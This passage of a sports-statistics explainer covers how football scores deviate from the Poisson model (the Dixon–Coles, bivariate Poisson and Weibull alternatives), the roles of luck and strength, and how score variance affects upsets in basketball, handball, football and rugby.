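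Some data sets show no excess variance. *UEFA EURO 2020* (Fedrizzi, Canal and Micciolo, 2022) reports a mean of 2.65 and a variance of 2.43 for total goals in normal time across the tournament's 51 matches. The typical wait for a goal was 24 minutes, close to the predicted 23.6. But with only 51 matches, chance alone would often move the ratio of variance to mean by 20%, so an excess as small as the Bundesliga's could easily go unnoticed. Adding the two teams' goals together also hides differences in strength, since a mismatch raises one team's scoring rate and lowers the other's.

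*A nonparametric test for Cox processes* (2016) has a similar limitation. It found no significant departure from the Poisson model in Arsenal's scoring times from 2012 to 2015. Arsenal's true scoring rate must have varied, since the team played weak and strong opponents, at home and away. The test's failure to detect this suggests that the variation is small compared with ordinary chance.

### Strength, form and luck

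Heuer and Rubner (2008), in *Fitness, chance, and myths*, measured how much of a team's record comes from chance. They took each Bundesliga team's average goal difference per match over runs of N matches and calculated how widely the averages varied between teams. Luck tends to cancel out over long runs, while real differences in strength remain. The variance followed a straight line when plotted against 1/N:

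variance = 0.215 + 3.03/N

The 0.215 is the variance in true strength, and the second term is chance. Chance accounts for 93% of the variance after one match, half after about 14 matches, and still about 30% after a full season of 34. League points are noisier than goal difference, with chance accounting for 36% of their variance at the end of the season. If two teams finish ten points apart, the lower team has about a 24% probability of being the better one.

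That formula counts the luck of facing an easy or hard opponent as chance. A forecaster knows who the opponent is, so Heuer and colleagues split the variance of the goal difference in a single match differently. After allowing for home advantage, they attribute about 3 to chance and 0.44 to the known strengths of the two teams. Strength therefore explains about 13% of that variance.

Heuer and colleagues also looked for variation in how well a team plays from one match to the next, whether from injuries, weather or form. A team that is unusually good on the day should do better than expected in both halves, whereas luck in the first half should not carry over to the second. By comparing different parts of the same match, they estimated the variance from match-day effects at −0.04 ± 0.06. A true variance can't be negative, so the effect is probably close to zero. Red cards and injuries matter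 in the matches where they happen, but they happen too rarely to widen the distribution for a whole league.

Longer spells of form are slightly easier to detect. After four straight defeats, a Bundesliga team's chance of winning its next couple of matches was about 30% below its normal level for the season. Heuer and Rubner found no similar boost after four straight wins, when teams did a little worse than usual. Such runs are rare, and apart from them a team's strength hardly changed within a season. Most changes came over the summer break.

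The remaining source of uncertainty is error in estimating each team's strength. After 33 matches, this error has a variance of about 0.06 per team, or 0.12 for two teams. Adding this to the chance variance raises the total from about 3 to 3.12, an increase of 4%. Even if the forecaster knew nothing about the two teams except that they played in the Bundesliga, the total would be only about 3.44.

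### The Dixon–Coles correction

Heuer and colleagues found that treating the two teams' scores as independent works for most scorelines but underestimates how often games are drawn. Goalless draws were more than 20% more common than the model predicted, and one-goal wins were correspondingly rarer. Draws of 3–3 or higher were about as common as predicted.

Dixon and Coles (1997), in *Modelling association football scores and inefficiencies in the football betting market*, had already proposed a correction, using English league and cup matches from 1992 to 1995. They keep the Poisson grid but multiply the four lowest scorelines by factors that depend on one extra number, ρ. With λ for the home rate and μ for the away rate, the factors are:

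| Scoreline | Multiply by | Example with ρ = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 1 − λμρ | 5.5% becomes 6.6% |
| 1–0 | 1 + μρ | 9.9% becomes 8.8% |
| 0–1 | 1 + λρ | 6.1% becomes 5.0% |
| 1–1 | 1 − ρ | 10.9% becomes 12.0% |

When ρ is negative, the correction moves probability from 1–0 and 0–1 to 0–0 and 1–1. Each of the four probabilities changes by the absolute value of ρ times the original chance of a 1–1 draw. For the match with rates of 1.8 and 1.1, a ρ of −0.1 makes that change 1.1 percentage points, so the chance of a draw rises by 2.2 points, from 23.1% to 25.3%. The chance of a goalless draw rises by about a fifth, close to the excess in the Bundesliga.

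The correction doesn't change either team's own distribution of goals, so it doesn't make either team's scores more or less spread out. For example, it raises the probability of 0–0 by 1.1 percentage points and lowers the probability of 0–1 by the same amount, which leaves the home team's chance of scoring none unchanged.

Michels, Ötting and Karlis (2025), in *Extending the Dixon and Coles model*, show that the correction belongs to a larger group of distributions, the Sarmanov family. Each member has the form

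P(x, y) = P₁(x) × P₂(y) × [1 + ω q₁(x) q₂(y)]

where P₁ and P₂ are the two teams' own distributions, ω sets the strength of the dependence, and q₁ and q₂ determine which scorelines gain or lose. Each q must average zero over its team's possible scores, which keeps P₁ and P₂ unchanged. To recover the Dixon–Coles version, set ω to −ρ and make q₁ equal to −λ for no goals, 1 for one goal and 0 for anything more, with μ in place of λ for the away team.

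Other choices of q can adjust scorelines beyond the lowest four, and P₁ and P₂ can be negative binomial instead of Poisson, so a forecaster can correct the dependence and the spread separately. Michels and colleagues developed this extension for women's football, which had by far the largest excess variance in the older German data.

### Goals in common

Dimitris Karlis and Ioannis Ntzoufras took another approach in 2003, using a bivariate Poisson distribution. It treats the home score as A + C and the away score as B + C, where A, B and C are independent Poisson counts with rates λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃. The shared part C can stand for anything that raises both scores, such as an open match. Koopman and Lit (2017), in *Forecasting Football Match Results in National League Competitions*, give the probability of a score of x–y as

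P(x, y) = e^(−(λ₁+λ₂+λ₃)) × (λ₁^x / x!) × (λ₂^y / y!) × Σ C(x,k) C(y,k) k! [λ₃/(λ₁λ₂)]^k

The sum runs from k = 0 to the smaller of x and y, and C(x,k) is the number of ways to choose k goals from x. The home team scores λ₁ + λ₃ goals on average and the away team scores λ₂ + λ₃. The covariance between the scores, which measures how much they rise and fall together, is λ₃.

Shared goals raise the chance of a draw only if they replace some of the separate ones. As *Ranking soccer teams on basis of their current strength* points out, the shared goals cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Adding them to unchanged λ₁ and λ₂ therefore raises the scores but doesn't change the chances of a win, draw or loss. If the averages stay at 1.8 and 1.1 but 0.2 goals of each are shared, the separate goals have rates of 1.6 and 0.9, and the chance of a draw rises from 23.1% to 25.0%.

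The bivariate Poisson needs a correlation of about 0.14 between the two scores to produce this rise in draws, whereas the Dixon–Coles correction produces a slightly larger rise with a correlation below 0.01. Dixon and Coles add probability only to the draws that the Poisson model underestimates, while the bivariate Poisson changes the whole grid of scores. Karlis and Ntzoufras also tried adding probability directly to the diagonal, where the two scores are equal. If the probability of every score is cut by 3% and the freed probability is added to draws, the example's chance of a draw becomes 25.4%.

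A bivariate Poisson cannot describe scores that move in opposite directions, since λ₃ can't be negative. This may be a real limitation, because *A Bivariate Weibull Count Model for Forecasting Association Football Scores* (Boshnakov, Kharrat and McHale, 2016) found slightly negative dependence in Premier League data after allowing for team strength. Skinner and Freeman found no correlation in their World Cup scores. *On the dependence in football match outcomes* (2021) argues that the traditional assumptions about dependence do not always rest on solid arguments, and these conflicting results support that view. The evidence for extra draws in the Bundesliga is stronger than the evidence that the two scores generally rise together.

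### Changing the time between goals

Boshnakov and colleagues changed the waiting times between goals instead. In a Poisson process the chance of a goal in the next minute doesn't depend on how long ago the last one was. They replaced this with a Weibull distribution, in which the scoring rate at time t after the last goal is

h(t) = λ c t^(c−1)

When c is 1, the rate is constant and the scores are Poisson. When c is below 1, a goal is most likely soon after the previous one, so goals come in clusters and the scores are overdispersed. When c is above 1, goals are more evenly spaced and the scores vary less than under a Poisson model.

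The estimate of c for pooled away goals from five Premier League seasons was 0.85, which suggests clustering. When Boshnakov and colleagues gave each team its own attack and defence strengths, c was 0.98 for away teams and 1.05 for home teams. Neither is clearly different from 1, the Poisson value, given standard errors of about 0.05 and 0.04. As in the Bundesliga, most of the apparent departure from the Poisson came from mixing unequal teams.

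They then compared four models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. Lower values are better. Two of the models link the teams' scores with a copula, a function that joins two distributions into one and allows positive or negative dependence.

| Model | Parameters | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Poisson | 61 | 6,650 |
| Independent Weibull | 63 | 6,644 |
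| Poisson with copula | 62 | 6,638 |
| Weibull with copula | 64 | 6,628 |

The most elaborate model fits best, by a margin that statisticians would take seriously. But it gives the actual scorelines only about 1% more probability on average, which would raise a 10% chance to 10.1%.

A small improvement in a model can still be valuable to someone who bets only when the model disagrees with the bookmaker. In simulated bets on the results of 1,020 later matches, the elaborate model made a profit of 21.2% on the money staked, and the independent Poisson model made 11.9%. The difference was only 6.5 units of profit from more than 600 bets with each model, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

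### Better distributions or better rates?

A forecaster with limited time has to choose between refining the shape of the distribution and improving the two scoring rates. The match with rates of 1.8 and 1.1 gives a rough idea of how much this choice matters.

| Version of the forecast | Home win | Draw | Away win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Poisson | 53.8% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| Dixon–Coles, ρ = −0.1 | 52.7% | 25.3% | 22.0% |
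| Bivariate Poisson, λ₃ = 0.2 | 53.8% | 25.0% | 21.2% |
| Negative binomial for the home team, rate standard deviation 0.8 | 51.2% | 23.3% | 25.5% |
| Independent Poisson, home rate 1.6 instead of 1.8 | 49.0% | 24.9% | 26.2% |

An error of 0.2 goals in one rate changes the home team's chance of winning more than switching to any of the new distributions does. The negative binomial row assumes an unusually uncertain rate. With a more realistic standard deviation of 0.35, the home team's chance would fall by only about half a percentage point.

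Errors of 0.2 goals are common. The estimation variance of 0.12 in the Bundesliga means the expected goal difference is typically off by about 0.35 goals, even with 33 matches of evidence for each team. In the example, an error that size changes the chance of a home win by about 8 percentage points. A wider distribution makes the forecast slightly less confident, but it doesn't correct the error in the average.

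Discounting extreme records can improve a forecast, because they usually reflect some luck. Heuer and Rubner calculate that after a full season the best estimate of a team's true goal difference per match is 0.71 times the observed one. A team that finishes a 34-match season with a goal difference of +34 was probably about 0.7 goals per match better than average and owed the other 0.3 to luck.

How quickly a model discounts old results also matters. Dixon and Coles used a rate that halves a result's weight in about a year, while Boshnakov and colleagues used a slower one that takes more than three years. Koopman and Lit let team strengths change from week to week and tested their forecasts on seven seasons in six European leagues. Their most accurate model combined these changing strengths with scores for both teams, and did better than models of only the goal difference or the result.

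For a league match between familiar teams, independent Poisson scores with a Dixon–Coles correction are usually enough. The correction is worth making because it adds about two percentage points to the chance of a draw with only one extra parameter. For the chance that a team scores five or more, the negative binomial in the example gives 6.1% where the Poisson gives 3.6%, so the extra spread matters when forecasting a rout. It also matters in women's leagues with a few dominant clubs and in qualifiers between countries that rarely meet, where scoring rates are hardest to estimate.

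## How does the spread change the chance of an upset?

A wider spread of scores makes an upset more likely, even if neither team's average changes, because random variation is more likely to exceed the favourite's expected lead. The ratio of the expected lead to the spread describes most of this effect, and coaches can use it to decide when a gamble is worth taking. It works well in basketball but less well in football, where the shape of each team's score distribution also matters.

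### The lead divided by the spread

Suppose team A averages μ_A points with a standard deviation of σ_A, and team B averages μ_B with a standard deviation of σ_B. If the two scores are independent, the margin has a mean of μ_A − μ_B and a variance of σ_A² + σ_B². In a high-scoring sport the margin adds up many small contributions, so it roughly follows the normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. Team A's chance of winning is then

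P(A wins) = Φ(Z), where Z = (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)

Z is A's expected lead divided by the standard deviation of the margin, and Φ(Z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below Z.

A 6-point favourite loses about 27% of the time when the margin's standard deviation is 10 points (Z = 0.6), 31% when it is 12, 34% when it is 15 and 42% when it is 30. A wider spread raises the underdog's chance of winning towards 50% but not above it, because the distribution of margins stays centred on the favourite's lead.

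A change in the spread affects the chance of an upset most in fairly one-sided matches. If the standard deviation rises by 10%, the chance of an upset goes up by 1.6 percentage points when Z starts at 0.5, by 2.3 points when it starts at 1 and by 1.2 points when it starts at 2. In the last case, though, the underdog's chance starts at only 2.3%, so it rises by half.

Gregory (2018) gives half-time figures for US college games in *Do basketball scoring patterns reflect illegal point shaving or optimal in-game adjustments?* Teams that bookmakers favoured by 4 points or fewer led at half-time by an average of 1.2 points, with a standard deviation of 8.6. Teams favoured by more than 20 points led by an average of 13.8, with a standard deviation of 9.4. Using the formula, the chance of a half-time upset is about 45% for the first group and 7% for the second. The spread is nearly the same in both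 groups, so almost all the difference in upset chance comes from the expected lead.

### Wider distributions in football

For the football match with scoring rates of 1.8 and 1.1, Z is 0.7/1.70, or 0.41, which implies that the underdog wins 34% of the time. The scoreline grid gives the underdog only 23%, because it counts draws separately and the smooth curve does not. Counting half of the grid's draws as underdog wins raises its figure to 34.6%, so the formula is sound if draws are split evenly between the teams. Treating every margin between −0.5 and +0.5 on the curve as a draw works better, and gives 55% for the favourite, 21% for a draw and 24% for the underdog.

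Replacing each Poisson with a negative binomial, which allows for an uncertain scoring rate, widens both distributions without changing their means. The negative binomial's variance is μ + μ²/r, where μ is the mean and r is the shape parameter, also called the size, so a smaller size means a wider spread. With a size of 5, the variances rise from 1.8 and 1.1 to 2.45 and 1.34, and the margin's standard deviation rises from 1.70 goals to 1.95.

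| Outcome | Both Poisson | Both negative binomial, size 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite wins | 53.8% | 51.9% |
| Draw | 23.1% | 22.8% |
| Underdog wins | 23.1% | 25.3% |
| 0–0 | 5.5% | 8.0% |
| 1–1 | 10.9% | 9.5% |
| 2–2 | 5.4% | 4.1% |

The chance of an upset rises by about two percentage points, and the favourite's chance of winning falls by nearly as much. The total chance of a draw hardly changes, although under the bell curve it would have fallen from 21% to 19%. Each team is now more likely to score no goals, and the extra goalless draws almost make up for the lost 1–1s and 2–2s.

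A size of 5 gives the favourite about as much uncertainty as in the earlier example of the doubtful striker. The effect would be smaller in an ordinary league match, where there is less uncertainty.

### When an underdog should give up points

Teams can also widen the spread on purpose. The physicist Brian Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, worked out how many points an underdog should be willing to give up, on average, in exchange for more variance. He treats each play as an independent attempt that succeeds with probability p and is then worth v points. A team that runs the play N times has

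mean = v × N × p

variance = v² × N × p × (1 − p)

and if it mixes several kinds of play, their means and variances add. Because v is squared, a few valuable successes produce more variance than many small ones.

In basketball, a team that makes 50% of its two-point shots averages one point per shot, with a variance of 1. If it makes a third of its three-point shots, the average is the same but the variance is 2. A team that shoots at both rates should take threes when it expects to lose and twos when it expects to win.

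The choice is harder if shooting threes lowers a team's average score. In Skinner's main example, a team makes 50% of its twos but only 30% of its threes. Switching to threes lowers its average by 10%, to 0.9 points per shot, and raises its variance by about 90%, to 1.89. Its opponent shoots only twos and makes 55% of them, for an average of 1.1 and a variance of 0.99.

Suppose the team is s points behind and each side has N possessions left. If it shoots twos it expects to fall another 0.1N behind, and if it shoots threes another 0.2N. The two values of Z are

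twos: Z = −(s + 0.1N) / √(1.99N)

threes: Z = −(s + 0.2N) / √(2.88N)

They are equal when s = 0.39N. The team should shoot threes when its deficit is larger than 0.39 points for each possession left, and twos when it is smaller. Skinner compared this threshold with an exact calculation that adds up every possible combination of scores, and the two agreed closely when about ten or more possessions remained.

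With 20 possessions left the threshold is about 8 points, and the formula gives these chances of winning:

| Points behind | Shooting only twos | Shooting only threes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.1% | 14.6% |
| 8 | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 12 | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The gamble can double the chance of a comeback, but only when that chance is already tiny. Gambling at 4 points down is too early and lowers the chance by 2.5 percentage points, far more than any increase elsewhere in the table.

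With 100 possessions left, the threshold is 39 points, so this team should almost never start a game by shooting only threes. The reduction in its average score grows in proportion to the number of possessions, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. Over a long game the average therefore matters more than the spread, and a team does best to maximize its average score.

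Real teams don't switch completely between twos and threes, because defenders adjust and a shot gets worse the more a team uses it. *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* models a team that makes 50% of its threes when it rarely tries them, with that rate falling by 4 percentage points for every extra tenth of its shots that are threes. If the team always makes 50% of its twos, the best long-run share of threes is 21%. The best share is well above that when the team is far behind with few possessions left.

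### Fewer possessions

An underdog can also raise its chances by shortening the game. In Skinner's stalling example, a team that makes 50% of its two-point shots faces one that makes 55%, and each normally takes 16 seconds per possession. If the underdog used all 24 seconds that the rules allow, each side's possessions in a 40-minute game would fall from 75 to 60. By the formula, the underdog's chance of winning would rise from 27% to 29%.

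Stalling helps a team that is ahead. It can also help one that is slightly behind, if enough time remains, because the stronger opponent would otherwise use the extra possessions to pull further away. With 20 minutes left, the break-even deficit in this example is a little over 3 points. This assumes that the team shoots as well at the end of a long possession as it normally does. If it shoots worse, stalling helps in fewer situations.

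A favourite, unlike an underdog, should be willing to give up some points on average to reduce the variance. One way is to foul on purpose, which gives the opponent two free throws worth a point each instead of a shot worth two. If the opponent makes both kinds of shot at the same rate, its average score is unchanged but the variance is halved. *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* gives an example in which the opponent makes 50% of its twos and 55% of its free throws, so fouling gives away points on average. It still raises the favourite's chance of winning when the lead is big enough and time is short. With ten possessions left, the break-even lead by the Z formula is about 6 points.

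### Are the plays independent?

Skinner's variance formula requires plays to be independent of one another. Scoring streaks would widen the spread, as with goals in football. Skinner cites an analysis of NBA shooting that found almost no streaks. Skinner and Goldman (2015), in *Optimal Strategy in Basketball*, list later studies that found some dependence, including slightly better shooting after a success, worse shooting under pressure and better shooting just after a timeout. They consider these effects too small to change a team's strategy.

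The score itself affects play more strongly. Gregory found that in the last five minutes of college games, a ten-point change in the lead changes the length of an average possession by more than two seconds, because leading teams stall and trailing teams hurry. Half-time leads are almost symmetric around their average, but the final margins of heavy favourites have a longer tail of big wins.

In 2006 the economist Justin Wolfers took that skew as a sign of corruption. He assumed that honest margins would be symmetric, and estimated that players in about 6% of games with a strong favourite were holding down the margin to help gamblers. Gregory applied the same test to simulated games in which teams tried only to win, and it wrongly indicated cheating in about 7% of the games with the heaviest favourites. So even in basketball the bell curve is an approximation, and assuming that margins are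 symmetric can lead to serious errors.

### Dean Oliver's earlier advice

The basketball analyst Dean Oliver argued that underdogs should take risks long before Skinner quantified the idea. Oliver's *Basketball's Bell Curve* (1995) fits bell curves to the scores of NBA teams in the 1994–95 season, when home teams averaged about 103 points and visitors about 100. Oliver used the overlap between the curves, with a small correction because teams tend to play up or down to their opponents, to estimate that home teams should win 58.7% of games, and they actually won 59.7%.

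Oliver concluded that inconsistency pulls every team towards winning half its games, which helps bad teams and hurts good ones. He criticized the University of Kentucky's coach, Rick Pitino, for giving a very talented team a style built on three-pointers and a pressing defence, which he thought better suited to an underdog. (Kentucky won the national title that season anyway, as strong favourites often do even when they take unnecessary risks.)

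Oliver's numerical example overstates how many points an underdog can give up for a riskier style. He imagines a team that expects to lose 106–104 and adopts a riskier style that makes the expected score 107–103, and says that its chances may still improve. The expected deficit has doubled from 2 points to 4, so Z improves only if the margin's standard deviation more than doubles. In Skinner's example, switching every shot from twos to threes raises the standard deviation by only 20%. With that increase, a team expecting to lose by 2 points could give up to another 0.4 points without lowering Z, and a team expecting to lose by 10 could give up to another 2.

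A follow-up article, *What Strategies Are Risky?* (1996), adds the covariance of the two teams' scores to the formula:

standard deviation of the margin = √(Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B))

The margin varies less when the two teams' scores have a positive covariance. A pressing defence lowers the covariance because it tends to produce either a steal and an easy basket or an easy basket for the opponent. Slowing the game raises the variance of both teams' scoring, which Oliver measures per 100 possessions, because luck evens out less over fewer possessions.

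### Do real teams gain by gambling?

The advice to slow down did badly in its first test. *Putting Theories to the Test*, by John Ezekowitz and Andrew Cohen, published by Harvard Sports Analysis, examined tempo and upsets in the US college tournament. Harvard Sports Analysis reported a week later that a faster tempo was associated with success for the underdog. But pace depends partly on the score. A favourite that falls behind will hurry and foul, which adds possessions to games in which an upset is happening. One reader suggested using the pace of the first 30 minutes instead, which would largely avoid the problem.

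The evidence on three-point shooting fits Skinner's threshold better. *Risk Taking Behavior in Tournaments* (Grund, Höcker and Zimmermann, 2010) found that trailing teams in the 2007–08 NBA season shot more threes. In the vast majority of cases this didn't help, and it raised the chance of winning only for teams that were far behind.

In *Live by the Three, Die by the Three?*, Goldman and Rao used four years of NBA play-by-play data to test whether teams take more risk exactly when risk is worth more. Trailing teams did, but leading teams became more cautious as their leads shrank, when they should have become less cautious because their wins were no longer safe.

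The extra variance of a three-point shot doesn't help a team that is level or one point behind on the last shot of a game, because any basket puts it ahead and the third point makes no difference. *Decisions in the Basketball Endgame* (2025) covers such shots in the NBA from 2010 to 2025. In the latest seasons, players other than the team's star made more than 40% of their twos in this situation, while stars made barely 30% of their threes. Yet teams had their star shoot a three almost three times as often as at the start of the period.

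Handball provides a cleaner test of how spread affects upsets when the mean stays fixed. A team may replace its goalkeeper with a seventh outfield player, which makes it likelier to score but leaves its own goal empty. Neuberg and Thiem (2022), in *Risk-taking in contests with heterogeneous players and intermediate Information*, studied two seasons of the top German league and found that the gain in attack almost exactly matched the loss on the opponent's next possession. Underdogs that used the tactic early won more often than similar teams that didn't, and favourites that used it early lost more often, as the Z formula predicts. But this comparison included only 28 underdogs and 19 favourites. Late in matches, the tactic helped trailing favourites and made no difference to trailing underdogs.

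*Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* confirms theoretically that a contestant should maximize variability in a weak position and minimize it in a strong one, but finds that an intermediate level is sometimes best in a middling position.

### When a few events decide the result

The Z formula uses only means and variances, so it is inaccurate when one or two successes can decide the result. In another of Skinner's examples, from American football, a short pass has a 25% chance of gaining 10 yards, and a desperate long throw, the "Hail Mary", has a 2% chance of gaining 50. For a team that needs 50 yards in ten plays, the formula gives either approach about a 3.5% chance. The actual chances are 18% for the long throws, at least one of which must succeed, and 8% for the short passes, which must succeed at least five times. Skinner notes that the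 formula is less accurate for the Hail Mary because the team needs only one to work.

Ties also complicate the comparison. Skinner and Goldman describe a contest of ten shots in which a player takes either twos at 60% or threes at 40%. Both average 12 points, with variances of 9.6 and 21.6. They advise taking threes against a friend who is expected to score 15. If the friend scores exactly 15, however, the player wins outright about 17% of the time with either shot. The advantage of threes is then a 20% chance of a tie, which is impossible with twos because 15 is odd.

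Football has both problems. If one team has two chances, each with a 50% probability of becoming a goal, and the other has ten chances at 10% each, both have 1.0 expected goals, so Z is zero and the teams look equal. But the team with two good chances wins 36% of the time, draws 33% and loses 31%.

The table covers the team with ten poor chances. The last three columns give the result for each number of goals it might score, given that its opponent has a 25% chance of scoring no goals, a 50% chance of scoring one and a 25% chance of scoring two.

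| Goals from ten poor chances | Probability | Wins | Draws | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.9% | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| 1 | 38.7% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 19.4% | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 or more | 1.3% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Wins minus losses in each row come to −75 with no goals, 0 with one, +75 with two and +100 with three or more. The first and second goals therefore add 75 points each, the third adds 25, and any further goals add nothing. If every goal added 75, two teams with the same average would be exactly equal. The ten-chance team scores three or more in 7% of matches, and its goals beyond the second count fully towards its average but add little to its results. To keep the average at 1.0, it must also fail to score in 35% of matches, compared with 25% for its opponent.

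The effect isn't large, but it matters in a league table. In the coin-and-die simulation on danny.page, Team Coin earns 1.42 points per match and Team Die earns 1.34. OpenGoalApp's *When Quantity Beats Quality* applies the same kind of calculation to two invented clubs, Pot Shot FC and AFC Walkitin.

It also does not depend on every poor chance having the same probability. In Brandes's comparison of a penalty with nine poorer chances, the team with the penalty still wins slightly more often, 30.5% to 30.3%, when the probabilities of the nine chances range from 5% to 20%.

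Against a much stronger opponent, a team is more likely to win with ten poor chances than with two good ones. If the opponent's goals follow a Poisson distribution with a rate of 2.0, the team with ten poor chances wins 18% of the time and the team with two good ones 17%. Two goals are often not enough to win such a match, so the ten-chance team benefits from occasionally scoring three or four. It also loses slightly more often, because it draws less.

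In football, then, it matters which team has the wider spread, although the Z formula treats both teams' variance the same. The chances below come from widening one team's distribution at a time in the match with rates of 1.8 and 1.1.

| Negative binomial of size 5 for | Favourite wins | Draw | Underdog wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team | 53.8% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| Favourite only | 51.1% | 23.3% | 25.6% |
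| Underdog only | 54.6% | 22.3% | 23.1% |
| Both teams | 51.9% | 22.8% | 25.3% |

All of the extra upsets come from the favourite's spread. With a wider distribution, the favourite scores no goals more often, and its average stays the same because it also has more big scores, mostly in matches it would have won anyway. A wider distribution raises the underdog's chance of scoring three or more goals from 10% to 12%, but it also raises its chance of scoring none from 33% to 37%, and the two changes cancel out. A forecaster who is unsure whether the favourite's striker will play should therefore raise the chance of an upset, while the same doubt about the underdog's striker, with the average unchanged, makes almost no difference.

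## Why do weaker teams win more often in low-scoring sports?

When goals are rare, the stronger team has few chances to turn its advantage into a lead, and luck decides more of the results. If both teams' scoring rates rise in the same proportion, the expected lead grows faster than the random spread around it, so the favourite becomes more likely to win. Real sports broadly fit this account, but they also differ in how evenly matched their teams are, which can produce upsets too. Draws also complicate the comparison, because low-scoring sports have many of them and studies count them in different ways.

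### More goals between the same teams

If the match with scoring rates of 1.8 and 1.1 had k times as many goals, still in the ratio 18 to 11, the expected lead would be 0.7k goals. The standard deviation of the goal difference would be only 1.70√k, because the variance grows in proportion to the number of goals. Z, the expected lead divided by the standard deviation, would be 0.41√k.

A match with k times the goals is like k ordinary matches with the scores added up. The stronger team has an advantage in every match, while good luck in one partly cancels bad luck in another.

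| Scoring rates | Expected lead | Standard deviation | Z | Favourite wins | Draw | Underdog wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 1.1 (total 2.9) | 0.7 | 1.70 | 0.41 | 53.8% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 3.6 and 2.2 (total 5.8) | 1.4 | 2.41 | 0.58 | 64.4% | 14.5% | 21.1% |
| 18 and 11 (total 29) | 7 | 5.39 | 1.30 | 88.8% | 3.2% | 8.0% |

Doubling the number of goals lowers the underdog's chance of winning by only two percentage points. It raises the favourite's by more than ten, mostly because fewer matches end in a draw. At 29 goals, draws are rare and the underdog wins about one match in twelve.

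This assumes that the ratio between the teams' expected goals stays the same. If the better team were expected to lead by 0.7 goals at any level of scoring, extra goals would help the underdog, because only the spread would grow. With 29 goals, Z would be 0.13. A constant ratio is usually the more natural assumption because a change such as a wider goal would let in more shots from both teams.

### The most uncertain scoring rate

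In *On outcome uncertainty and scoring rates in sport*, Scarf, Parma and McHale (2019) define a "Poisson match" as one in which the two teams' scores are independent Poisson variables. They prove that as both teams' scoring rates rise in the same proportion, the stronger team's chance of winning approaches 100%, however close the two teams are.

The proof takes a number s greater than 1 and raises it to the power of the underdog's score minus the favourite's. The result is at least 1 whenever the underdog wins or draws, and it is never negative. The chance that the underdog avoids defeat therefore cannot exceed the average of this quantity. If the favourite's rate is λ and the underdog's is μ, the average is e^(μ(s−1) + λ(1/s−1)). Setting s to √(λ/μ) gives

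P(underdog wins or draws) ≤ e^(−(√λ − √μ)²)

Multiplying both rates by k multiplies the exponent by k, so the limit shrinks towards zero. The limit is loose, at 42% for rates of 18 and 11 when the true figure is 11%, but it falls to 0.02% for rates of 180 and 110. The chance of a draw also approaches zero as scoring rises, so two equal teams each approach a 50% chance of winning.

At the other extreme, where nobody ever scores, every match ends 0–0 and the result is again certain. The scoring rate that makes the result most uncertain must lie between these extremes. *A Point on Conversion*, a plainer account that Scarf, Parma and McHale wrote for the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, puts this rate at about 2–1 when one team is twice as strong as the other. Football averages about three goals a match, which is close to the rate that gives the weaker team its best chance.

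The table below gives the probabilities for a match in which one team's scoring rate is twice the other's.

| Average goals in the match | Stronger team wins | Draw | Weaker team wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16.6% | 75.6% | 7.9% |
| 1.5 | 47.0% | 34.9% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 60.6% | 21.2% | 18.3% |
| 6 | 73.0% | 12.2% | 14.8% |
| 12 | 84.7% | 6.0% | 9.3% |

The weaker team's chance of winning peaks at 18.7%, near 2.2 goals, and barely changes between 1.5 and 3. The peak exists only because draws count for nothing here. If each draw counts as half a win, the weaker team's share falls steadily from 50% as scoring rises from zero.

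More scoring makes the favourite almost certain to win only if the teams' scoring rates are known. Scarf, Khare and Alotaibi (2021), in *On skill and chance in sport*, show that overdispersion weakens the effect of extra scoring. When a team's rate varies from match to match, the uncertainty about that rate grows in proportion to the number of goals, so extra goals don't average it out. Suppose each team's rate has a standard deviation of 40% of its mean, which they treat as large. A team outscored on average in a ratio of 18 to 11 would still win about 20% of the time, however many goals the sport produced.

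### Rugby's extra scores

International rugby union has moved well down that table as scoring has increased. Scarf and colleagues counted the tries, conversions, penalties and drop goals in 1,366 matches between the eight leading national teams from 1960 to 2016, and found that the number of scores per match more than doubled. *A Point on Conversion* describes this as a change from a 4–2 game to an 8–4 game or higher. If one team is twice as strong as the other, going from 4–2 to 8–4 would cut the weaker team's chance of winning from 15% to 9%.

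Rugby scoring doesn't quite fit a Poisson model. A conversion can only follow a try, different types of score earn different numbers of points, and in several decades very low and very high counts were more common than expected under a Poisson distribution. But the two teams' counts were almost uncorrelated, and Scarf and colleagues consider the model a reasonable approximation.

One study used 942 matches to estimate the strengths of the 20 teams at the 2015 Rugby World Cup, then simulated the tournament 10,000 times under each of four scoring systems. It counted a win as a surprise if the loser's win percentage in a simulated league of all 20 teams was at least 20 percentage points higher than the winner's.

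| Scoring system | Surprise results | Draws | New Zealand win the tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current points and scoring rates | 5.0% | 1.6% | 50% |
| Current points, 1960s scoring rates | 8.1% | 4.5% | 40% |
| Points only for conversions and drop goals | 9.0% | 11.1% | 46% |
| The same, with half as many successful conversions | 17.2% | 21.3% | 36% |

New Zealand remained the best team under every scoring system but won less often. The simulation reduces the number of scores that count and holds everything else fixed. Scarf and colleagues acknowledge that real teams would adapt. If a try earned nothing without its conversion, teams would probably go for more tries, which would undo part of the effect.

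They favour less scoring because they expect closer contests to attract more interest. *Which sport is becoming more predictable?* (2024), an analysis of more than 300,000 matches in nine sports, also assumes that the public prefers some doubt about the winner. A review that Scarf and colleagues cite found mixed evidence for this preference.

### Upsets in five leagues

Ben-Naim, Vazquez and Redner (2006), in *Parity and Predictability of Competitions*, measured upsets in more than 300,000 games from five leagues. They reconstructed the standings on the day of every game and treated the team with the worse record as the underdog. The upset frequency is the share of games the underdog won, with a tie counting as half a win. They left out games between teams with equal records or no record yet.

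| League | Years | Upset frequency | Ties | Underdog wins outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
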